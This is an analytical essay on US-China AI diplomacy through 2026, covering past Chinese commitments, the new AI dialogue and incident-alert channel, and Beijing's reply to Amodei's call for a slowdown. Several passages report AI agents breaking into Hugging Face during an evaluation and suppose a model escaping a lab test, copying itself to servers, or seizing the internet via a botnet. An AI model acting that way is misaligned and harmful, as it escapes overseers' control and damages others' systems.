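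In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that levels of the banned gas CFC-11 were falling more slowly than expected. A team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the extra emissions to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Makers of insulating foam there had apparently gone back to the gas because it was cheap. Beijing disputed some of the findings at first but sent inspectors to thousands of factories, and by 2019 the emissions had dropped sharply. Companies, not the state, seem to have been cheating, and the state stopped them once foreigners could measure the emissions.

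China restricted embryo editing through domestic law, without a promise to another government. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A 2003 regulation already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

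Beijing punished a researcher whose work had put China first in the world, and it closed the field to others. It gave up little, since edited babies offered no military advantage and had brought China much bad publicity. The law does not restrict laboratory research on embryos, so, much like China's AI rules, it limits a use rather than the underlying ability.

### Why some promises lasted

| Commitment | Could outsiders check it? | Cost of breaking it | Wording | What China gained by keeping it | Result |
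|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 2015 | Partly; intent stays hidden | Threat of US sanctions | Depends on intent | Avoided sanctions | Partly kept, then apparently broken |
| Spratly Islands, 2015 | Yes, by satellite | None agreed | Undefined | Little | Contradicted within about a year |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | Damage to reputation, renewed testing by others | Clear for large tests, disputed for tiny ones | Others also stopped | Kept for large tests, disputed below |
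| Ozone, 1991 | Yes, from the air | Trade restrictions, loss of funds | Listed chemicals and dates | Money, trade, a protected ozone layer | Kept by the state, with cheating by companies |
| Edited embryos, 2021 | Poorly | Prison, for individuals | Fairly clear | Repaired reputation | No known breach |

Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and several of these features occur together. China's own interest seems to matter most. It helps explain every promise that lasted, including the embryo ban, which had no foreign checks. Checking mattered when that interest was mixed, as it was for a provincial foam maker. In the Spratlys, where China had strong reasons to build and faced no agreed penalty, good satellite pictures did not stop construction.

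By these standards, most of what Beijing has offered on AI resembles the Spratly statement. The term "human control" still has no agreed definition. The Lima statement on nuclear launches is worded more narrowly, but it provides no way to verify compliance. McGuire calls the Lima statement sensible but doesn't expect another like it, because he can't think of another military capability where both countries would give up the advantages of AI.

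A cap on training runs could be worded as clearly as the ozone rules, with a number of computing operations in place of a list of chemicals, but violations would be harder to detect. CFCs drift across borders, where other countries' instruments can measure them, while a training run's heat and electricity use resemble those of any other work in a data centre. Scientists took about five years to notice the extra CFC-11 emissions that began around 2013. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but a secret AI project might finish in months. The threshold also matters, as it does for nuclear tests, because better algorithms would make runs below the cap more dangerous every year.

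In 2015 Obama could threaten sanctions that he hadn't yet imposed, but Washington already withholds its most advanced chips. McGuire's plan to close every loophole would leave it with less to threaten unless it also offered to lift the controls in return for good behaviour. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) assumes that China will never agree to permanent second place, and proposes that Washington use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal, which would keep the punishment in reserve.

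### How good are the replies?

Coordination advocates can reply that mixed motives don't make a commitment worthless. Asia Times says of WAICO that great-power competition "does not make the initiative insincere". China joined the Montreal Protocol partly for money and market access, and the ozone layer still benefited. But a promise made for side benefits may last only as long as they outweigh the gains from cheating. Those gains were small for CFCs and shrank as substitutes improved, whereas for AI they could grow as the models improve and would be largest when the limits mattered most.

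Advocates also say the hawks' evidence would look the same if Beijing were willing to restrain itself only in return for American restraint. Like a player in the assurance game, China would still complain about chips, refuse one-sided offers and keep building as long as the United States did.

That argument is right about Beijing's current AI policy, but advocates can't then cite the same ambiguous conduct as evidence of willingness. The argument also doesn't explain the hacking case. Obama said the United States did not steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and no accusations that it did are as well documented as the American ones against China. If he was telling the truth, the United States was already showing the restraint Beijing promised to match, and the Chinese theft resumed anyway. Chinese officials would answer that American agencies spied on China on a huge scale, but the agreement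 allowed espionage for national security.

Another reply is that governments write treaties because they distrust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that assure each side the other is also constrained. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that the first talks need only show each side enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, to keep suspicion from driving a reckless race.

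This reply is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that broken promises rule out every agreement, but it depends on China letting others check its compliance. McGuire denies that anyone could verify a deal at all, but he gives no technical argument for this. China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so it doesn't reject inspection on principle. But it had no large chemical arsenal that it wanted to keep. It does want nuclear weapons, and Kimmel thinks it is racing for parity in them instead of negotiating from behind. He considers this the better parallel to AI.

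Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial AI safety dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic than the former officials, who had seen first-hand what came of Chinese promises. Both samples are tiny, and Kimmel drew them largely from his own contacts.

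## US-China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round under Biden. The talks resumed under Trump in 2026. That September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, neither of which restricts what anyone may build.

### Geneva, May 2024

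Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI risks, but it took six months to arrange a meeting. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

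The two governments published separate summaries. The United States said both sides had explained their approaches to AI safety and that it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments announced no joint findings and no date for another meeting.

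McGuire's complaint that American experts faced Chinese diplomats is partly right. Yang managed relations with the United States and had no known background in AI. But by the Chinese account, his delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the CAC. The CAC had been approving chatbots for nine months by then, so its officials could have discussed safety testing. The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and was not made up of engineers either.

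The Chinese delegation did object to chip controls in Geneva, but this shows less than hawks suggest. American officials had said before the meeting that the controls were not up for negotiation. Silence might have looked like acceptance, so even a delegation sincerely interested in safety would probably have objected. The meeting does show that Beijing was unwilling to treat AI safety and American restrictions as separate subjects.

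Neither government has fully explained why no second round followed. After Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese summary mentioned another round "at an appropriate time", but none had taken place when Biden left office five months later. Both sides had reasons to wait, as an American election was approaching and the next president might drop any agreement. Washington was also still tightening its chip controls.

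That year the two governments co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, and Xi accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons six months after the Geneva talks. The lack of a second round is therefore only weak evidence that Beijing had lost interest in AI risk.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and said that he and Xi had discussed possible guardrails for AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of that summit and the next. But Beijing would not say in May who might lead its side in talks, and officials did not hold their first known session until September.

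American officials sent mixed signals just before the meeting. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). About a week later, he said the United States was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*).

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one short sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

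China's Commerce Ministry later described the session as the two countries' first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting is consistent with that description because diplomats held it outside the trade talks. The new arrangement gave AI a much more senior Chinese representative, since He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo. But He Lifeng and Bessent both handle economic policy, and neither government has named a technical team to work under them.

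The September talks also offered a small test of the charge that China discusses safety to get chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the American side had kept export controls out of its proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. China accepted within a week, which a government interested only in chips would have had little reason to do. Still, the channel would require little of Beijing, and the same officials were negotiating over tariffs, so Beijing may have expected goodwill on AI to help in those negotiations.

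### One agreement, two names

The governments announced their agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American text as a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's State Council published the Chinese text a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
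|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" |

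The two governments' wording is so close that diplomats must have settled most of it together, as they apparently did before Lima. The statements differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the State Council kept "AI", and the account of the agreement in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentions no such change.

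The American name for the talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", could mislead people who worry about AI catastrophe. It sounds like a dialogue about loss of control, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The agreement does not specify which risks the officials will discuss, so they could comply by discussing only fraud and hacking.

Officials on both sides soon set limits on the dialogue, for opposite reasons. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue it but wanted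 the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So Washington would resist any attempt to turn the dialogue into a source of international rules, while Beijing wants such rules but prefers to make them in the UN, where it can count on more support from developing countries.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter for AI because an attack by a runaway system might at first look like an attack by a government.

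### How the incident channel is meant to work

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

If an AI agent escaped from a test in a Chinese laboratory and began breaking into American computers, the laboratory would first have to notice and tell the Chinese government. Officials would then have to decide that the incident was serious and warn Washington. The Americans could use the warning to protect other networks. They would also have some reason to think that Beijing had not ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation.

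Each of these steps needs rules that the governments have not published. The *Fact Sheet* does not define an incident, as Stan points out. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what information each side would have to provide. In September Bessent described the threshold as incidents that could affect national security, but in November he spoke of "serious incidents". An agent copying itself onto a few rented servers might be a serious incident without yet threatening national security.

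The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which American agents attacked a platform that companies in both countries use, shows why the wording matters. Washington might have had to report it under a rule about serious incidents but not under a rule about national security. Neither government has said whether China would have to send the alert if a criminal in a third country downloaded an open-weight Chinese model, removed its safeguards and used it to attack an American hospital. Nor has either said how China would know about the attack.

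Governments have clearer rules for reporting nuclear accidents. China and the United States both belong to a 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross its border and affect their safety. It lists the facts to report, including the time, place and likely cause. An AI version would need a similar list, perhaps covering what the model did, which safeguards failed, whether copies are still running and how to recognise them.

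EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would operate the channel or what would happen after an alert. The operators would need to understand a technical warning at any hour and know which company or data centre to call. CAISI and the CAC's technical centre would be plausible choices, but neither government has named them.

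Neither government has promised to answer questions after a warning, share computer records or shut down the model involved. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Countries also have reasons not to report accidents. An alert could embarrass the government, expose a company to lawsuits and reveal to a rival what the model can do. In China, bad news may also be slow to reach the capital. The SARS epidemic began in Guangdong province in November 2002, but China did not officially report it to the World Health Organization until February 2003. The US government would have a similar problem if an American company hid an incident.

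Given these incentives, China's use of the channel would be much better evidence than its agreement to create it. Almost any Chinese government could accept a channel with no stated duties. Sending a prompt, accurate warning about a failure in a Chinese laboratory would have real drawbacks for China, and a government interested only in appearances would probably not do it. No such warning from either country is publicly known.

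### Bessent's plan for testing models

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. Sharing test methods would fit the second level of restraint. It would not oblige either government to test its companies' models or to delay any that failed.

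This was an American expectation, and the Chinese side is not known to have confirmed it. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the Chinese account of the speech, mentions the dialogue and its aim of guarding against shared risks, but not testing. It also says the countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, whereas Newsroom America reports Bessent as saying that it had begun.

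China could contribute its testing experience, including the CAC's chatbot tests and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations. But Bessent's wording covers testing before *release*, and some of the worst accidents could happen earlier, during an evaluation, as the Hugging Face attack did. To prevent a similar accident, the two sides would also have to discuss how laboratories isolate models during tests and use them internally.

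In the same speech, Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that their interests "will not always coincide". The two countries could still reasonably exchange test methods, since even rivals can both gain from knowing how to detect a deceptive model. Tests for biological weapons would be harder to exchange, because a detailed test can itself contain dangerous knowledge.

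### Shenzhen and the missing November round

The next exchange was supposed to take place by the end of November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese readout mentions neither a dialogue session nor progress on the incident channel.

No public report of the round is known, so it is unclear whether it took place. The officials may have met privately or postponed the session, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. The lack of a report is a little suspicious because China did publicise a different meeting. On 19 November, its Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, Ng reports. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI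 and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. That could explain why the trade talks moved faster.

The news site BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This would be the most important result of the talks if the phrase described tests that every frontier model must pass, or things that no company may build.

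The official record does not support that reading. In Xinhua's readout, Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety, but the readout contains no agreement on guardrails. No American readout of the Shenzhen meeting is known to compare it with. BigGo Finance does not list any guardrails, and reports that Trump said he and Xi had not gone into the definition of superintelligence. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in Shenzhen he spoke against global AI rules. The report may reflect a loose remark by one of the participants. Bessent's claim the next day about human involvement in military decisions is better sourced, but it also lacks a matching Chinese text.

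At the Shenzhen summit, Beijing kept talking about AI even as Washington restricted its access to chips. The United States had tightened controls on advanced AI chips just before the summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw this as a test of the improved relationship. In 2024 China had suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, but this time Xi went ahead with the meeting and again proposed coordination on AI. However, Beijing also had other interests to protect, including tariff cuts and a trade truce, and the comparison would be weaker if the November round never happened.

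The results of the talks fall mostly on the lower two of the four levels of restraint.

| Occasion | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views, no follow-up | Talking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Leaders discuss possible guardrails | Talking |
| New York, September 2026 | First AI session in the trade talks; US proposes incident alerts | Talking, with a proposal to share information |
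| Washington, September 2026 | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | Talking; a promise to share information |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | US expects an exchange on testing | Sharing information, if China agrees |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi calls for coordination; Bessent claims an understanding on military decisions | Talking; limiting uses only if China confirms the claim |

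### What should the talks try to achieve?

Under the most modest proposal, US and Chinese specialists would compare tests, agree on terms for describing failures and decide what an incident alert should include. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion at Brookings, a Washington think tank, that looked for workable steps like these. Such an exchange needs little trust and would not create the global governance that Kratsios opposes, but both governments could take part for years without slowing any dangerous project.

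Technical talks can still prepare for stronger agreements if governments ask the experts the right question. In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western scientists spent about seven weeks in Geneva studying how to detect nuclear tests. Their governments began formal negotiations on a test ban that October. The scientists did not settle how to detect every test, and the partial ban of 1963 left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. But they gave the diplomats something concrete to argue about. An equivalent group on AI would study how one country could check the size of another's training runs, a task that neither government has given the new dialogue.

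Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment favour parallel safety work, in which each government deals with the dangers at home and the two share what they learn when that helps both. This approach can survive a breakdown in the talks, because neither government needs the other's agreement to regulate its own companies. It could also provide some of the reassurance that an assurance game requires, if each side can see what the other is doing. Each could see the other's public rules on testing, but not a secret exemption for a military laboratory. Either government could also weaken its rules if it feared falling behind, much as American companies have weakened their own promises to pause.

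Advocates of binding limits think both approaches are too slow for the danger. They want a treaty that caps training and lets inspectors verify the cap. Talks on such a treaty would need people who can speak for the armed forces, the AI companies and the agencies that track chips, as well as trade officials. The negotiators would also have to decide whether export controls should be part of the deal, a question on which McGuire and Mallaby disagree. In September the two governments agreed on an alert channel without settling that dispute, but it would be much harder to agree on a cap on computing power without settling it.

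A government could support all three approaches at once, using technical exchanges to develop verification while tightening its own rules and negotiating a treaty. But the only stated purpose of the current dialogue is to exchange views. As far as is known, no American official has proposed a verified cap on training in these talks, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse one.

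## The 2026 call to slow AI and China's answer

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower progress in frontier AI. Several of his rivals agreed, and reporters asked the Chinese government for its view. This episode is the closest there has been to a direct test of Beijing's attitude to a slowdown, but it was a flawed one because the proposal came from a company executive who also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

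### The letter of 12 September

Employees of the leading American laboratories had raised the subject in July, in an open letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked Washington to support an international effort to build those tools, and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

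Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) notes that he was writing in a personal capacity. Amodei gave two reasons for his alarm. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

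By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they watch. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
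2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with serious attention to verification.

The third step involves China. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. He discussed the idea on CBS the next day, and the Chinese news site Guancha summarised his remarks in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), roughly "Whether or not AI brakes, China has to be dragged in". He said every side has a reason to get ahead because the military advantages are so large. He did not know whether a common limit was possible, but he thought countries should try.

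Amodei set demanding terms for a slowdown. According to Guancha, he warned that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States held back and China did not, so any deal would need strict verification. He also said a global slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term. Stan quotes him asking that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

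The size of the American lead helps explain why Amodei asked for both cooperation and restrictions. In May, US government testers had estimated that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, American companies could slow down by eight months at most before China caught up. Amodei wanted 12 to 24 months, so the other 4 to 16 would have to come from slowing China, either through an agreement or by withholding chips. He proposed to try both, though from Beijing's perspective withholding chips penalizes China before negotiations begin.

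According to Forlini, Amodei also said that, at a bare minimum, both governments should agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. This would add little, because China and the United States both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids them to develop such weapons by any method. Like the Lima statement on nuclear launches, a new promise would cover something neither government admits to wanting. It also wouldn't stop a terrorist from using a model to make a virus. To prevent that, the two governments would need rules about which models companies may release, and China's rules would have to cover the open-weight models that its companies give away.

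### Where Altman and Musk agreed

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI as capable as people is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gibson reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told his employees the company was considering a slowdown. The day before the letter appeared, Altman had suggested to *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. He then asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. Guancha reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also accepted the need for some slowing or supervision.

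The executives who replied agreed that AI should advance more slowly, and Altman also agreed that governments should coordinate the slowdown. It is unclear from Musk's three-word reply whether he also accepted Amodei's terms for China. It would be a mistake to treat the replies as a joint offer to Beijing that included chip controls, although the Chinese press tended to discuss them that way.

### What the Foreign Ministry said

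At a regular press conference on Monday 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun to comment on the letter. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman, Musk and others had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei had said a Chinese lead in AI would create risks for American national security.

Guo replied in two sentences, which Xinhua printed in full in Chinese. In the first, he said that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote AI that is open, inclusive and used for good. The rebuke came in the second, where he said, in literal translation, that "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only interfere with global AI governance and serve nobody's interest.

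Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), opens with "fear-mongering" where the Chinese has "threat narratives". "Fear-mongering" normally means exaggerating a danger, and since the subject was a call to slow AI for safety's sake, the obvious reading is that Beijing thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated. The Chinese phrase, *weixie xushi*, can mean a story in which AI threatens humanity, but it can also mean one in which China threatens America, which Chinese officials have complained about for decades under the name "China threat theory". Guo referred to "all kinds of" threat narratives, which could include both.

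Early readers had little chance to notice the second meaning, because several of the first reports left out half of the question.

| Published on 14 September | Whose remarks the report mentions | Does it include the claim that China's AI strength endangers the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, Chinese, 15:37 | Altman and Musk | No |
| China News Service, Chinese, 15:49 | Musk and others | Yes, as the view of Musk and others |
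| Xinhua, English, 16:43 | Amodei, Musk and Altman | No |
| Xinhua, Chinese, 21:57 | Amodei, Altman and Musk | Yes, as Amodei's view |
| Xinhua, English, 22:33 | Amodei, Altman and Musk | Yes, as Amodei's view |

In the 16:43 report, American executives asked for caution and China accused them of fear-mongering. Xinhua's fuller version six hours later, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), made the same reply look more like a response to being called a security risk. But Xinhua's Chinese headline suggested that China was answering the warnings about AI, because it added the words for "artificial intelligence" before "threat narratives", which Guo had not done.

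The same day, Stan attributed a harsher response to China's commerce ministry, citing the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper. The ministry reportedly called the letter "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". No ministry text with those words is known, so the Foreign Ministry's reply is a much safer guide to the official position.

### Slowing down, or the talk of a Chinese threat?

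Guo never mentioned slowing down. He also condemned "confrontation and vicious competition", which, from Beijing's side, more naturally describes chip controls and a permanent American lead than a proposal for everyone to slow down. On 11 September, the day before the letter, another ministry spokesperson had accused Anthropic of smearing China in a report on alleged Chinese misuse of its models.

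The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to expand on the ministry's view of the call to slow down, and asked how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. This time the question did not mention China as a threat, and Guo's answer was far milder. Guancha printed both exchanges. Guo said China had noted the remarks of people in the American AI industry. He added that the faster the technology develops, the more precisely governments must judge how to regulate it and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control.

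For "loss of control" he used *shikong*, the term Xi had first applied to AI in July, and most of the sentence closely follows Xi's Shanghai speech. So he was delivering a prepared line rather than announcing a new position. But the ministry chose that line to answer a question about slowing down, which suggests that the government doesn't regard all talk of AI danger as scaremongering.

Guo's other points were familiar. He mentioned the safety framework that TC260 had published the day before, and said China takes the inherent and secondary risks of AI seriously. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) takes its headline from his argument that all countries should take part and that the UN should be the main channel. He added that no single country or company could find an effective solution. That was probably a criticism of Amodei's second step,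 in which companies in democratic countries would set the pace among themselves.

The two answers suggest that the rebuke was aimed mainly at the description of China as a danger, but the Foreign Ministry may instead have softened its tone because of the headlines abroad, or because Xi was due in Washington the following week. Guo also answered both of the Bloomberg reporter's questions only in part. He spoke of preventing "abuse and misuse" without mentioning biological weapons, and he did not say whether AI should develop more slowly. Across its two answers in two days, the ministry neither supported nor rejected a slowdown.

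### Chinese commentators on the American lead

Commentators were less careful. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms policy, told the *Global Times* that Amodei's proposal was groundless and hostile. In Stan's summary, Xiang said Amodei admits that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China with restrictions and openly seeks a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also objected to the plan, pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. She does not oppose coordination as such, and has argued elsewhere that the two countries can build AI safety despite their distrust.

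Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said in Qi's report for the same newspaper that a front-runner whose lead is shrinking wants all its rivals to go more slowly. He predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it keeps going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, said that America habitually assumes other countries will do to it what it would do to them. But he also said that no country could handle AI alone and that the major economies had to coordinate.

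The complaint about the lead is accurate. Amodei wrote openly that pacing would work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Some Westerners made similar points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the attack on a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks how Amodei thinks China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that the letter was self-serving and its timing convenient, given that the gap between the two countries' models was shrinking.

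The commentators said much less about the second step, in which American companies would limit their own progress before China had agreed to anything. This would narrow the American lead. Amodei would let the companies slow down only as much as that lead allowed, but even that is a concession to a rival, and a Chinese strategist who believed the race was all that mattered should have welcomed it. Ma's answer is that the companies would never take this step.

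He has been partly wrong so far. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are small, and Amodei himself wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

People in China were still discussing the subject too. Gao Wen, the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao is a computer scientist with no power to set policy, but the Party chose him to lecture the Politburo on AI in 2018, so he is closer to its mainstream than the scientists who sign statements about extinction. His phrase echoes TC260's description of development as the "first priority".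 But someone who puts development first could still accept a limit that left room for most of it. Other senior Chinese scientists would balance development and limits differently. Yao and Zhang had signed the London statement in April, which called for delaying the release of dangerous models where necessary.

### How much of a refusal was it?

Hawks can say that Beijing heard the leaders of the world's strongest laboratories warn that AI might escape control, and answered with an accusation. Its only counter-proposal was to send the matter to the UN, the place least likely to produce a binding agreement between two rivals. George Chen of The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China needs nobody's permission to speed up or slow down. If he is right, a more polite letter would not have changed China's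 answer.

Coordination advocates respond that no government had made an offer, and that Trump had already rejected a slowdown by the time Guo spoke. They also say the terms favoured one side, and point out that Beijing agreed with Washington on an AI dialogue and an incident channel on 25 September, less than two weeks after the letter.

The first two answers are good. Amodei could not promise that OpenAI would slow down, let alone the Pentagon, so Guo had nothing to accept. If Guo had welcomed the letter, China would have endorsed a plan in which China's success is a danger and the chip controls it has protested against for years stay in place. Almost any Chinese government would have objected to that.

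The agreement of 25 September is weaker support. The two governments had been planning the visit for some time, so the dialogue was probably not a response to the letter. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini beforehand that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models, but that the countries still lacked a shared view on which models to test and how. The agreement shows that Beijing was still willing to talk about AI risk despite its anger on 14 September, but not what it thinks of slowing down.

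A better argument for the hawks is that China did not offer to slow down as soon as America did. With Trump against the idea, China could have made that offer with almost no risk of being held to it, and it would have embarrassed Washington in front of the developing countries that China wants to win over. A government that wanted a mutual slowdown, or only wanted to look as if it did, had an obvious reason to make the offer.

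Making the statement might have caused Beijing some difficulty. Chinese companies and local officials treat their leaders' words as instructions, and Beijing was telling them to spread AI through the whole economy. A spokesperson also can't invent a policy at a press conference. Even so, the silence is a little more likely from a government that does not want a slowdown than from one that does. As an illustration, assume that an unwilling Beijing would have replied as it did 90 percent of the time and a willing one 70 percent. An observer who began with a 20 percent chance that Beijing was willing to accept verified limits should then lower that estimate to about 16 percent. The episode is therefore weak evidence, though both camps cite it as decisive.

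### What a fair test would look like

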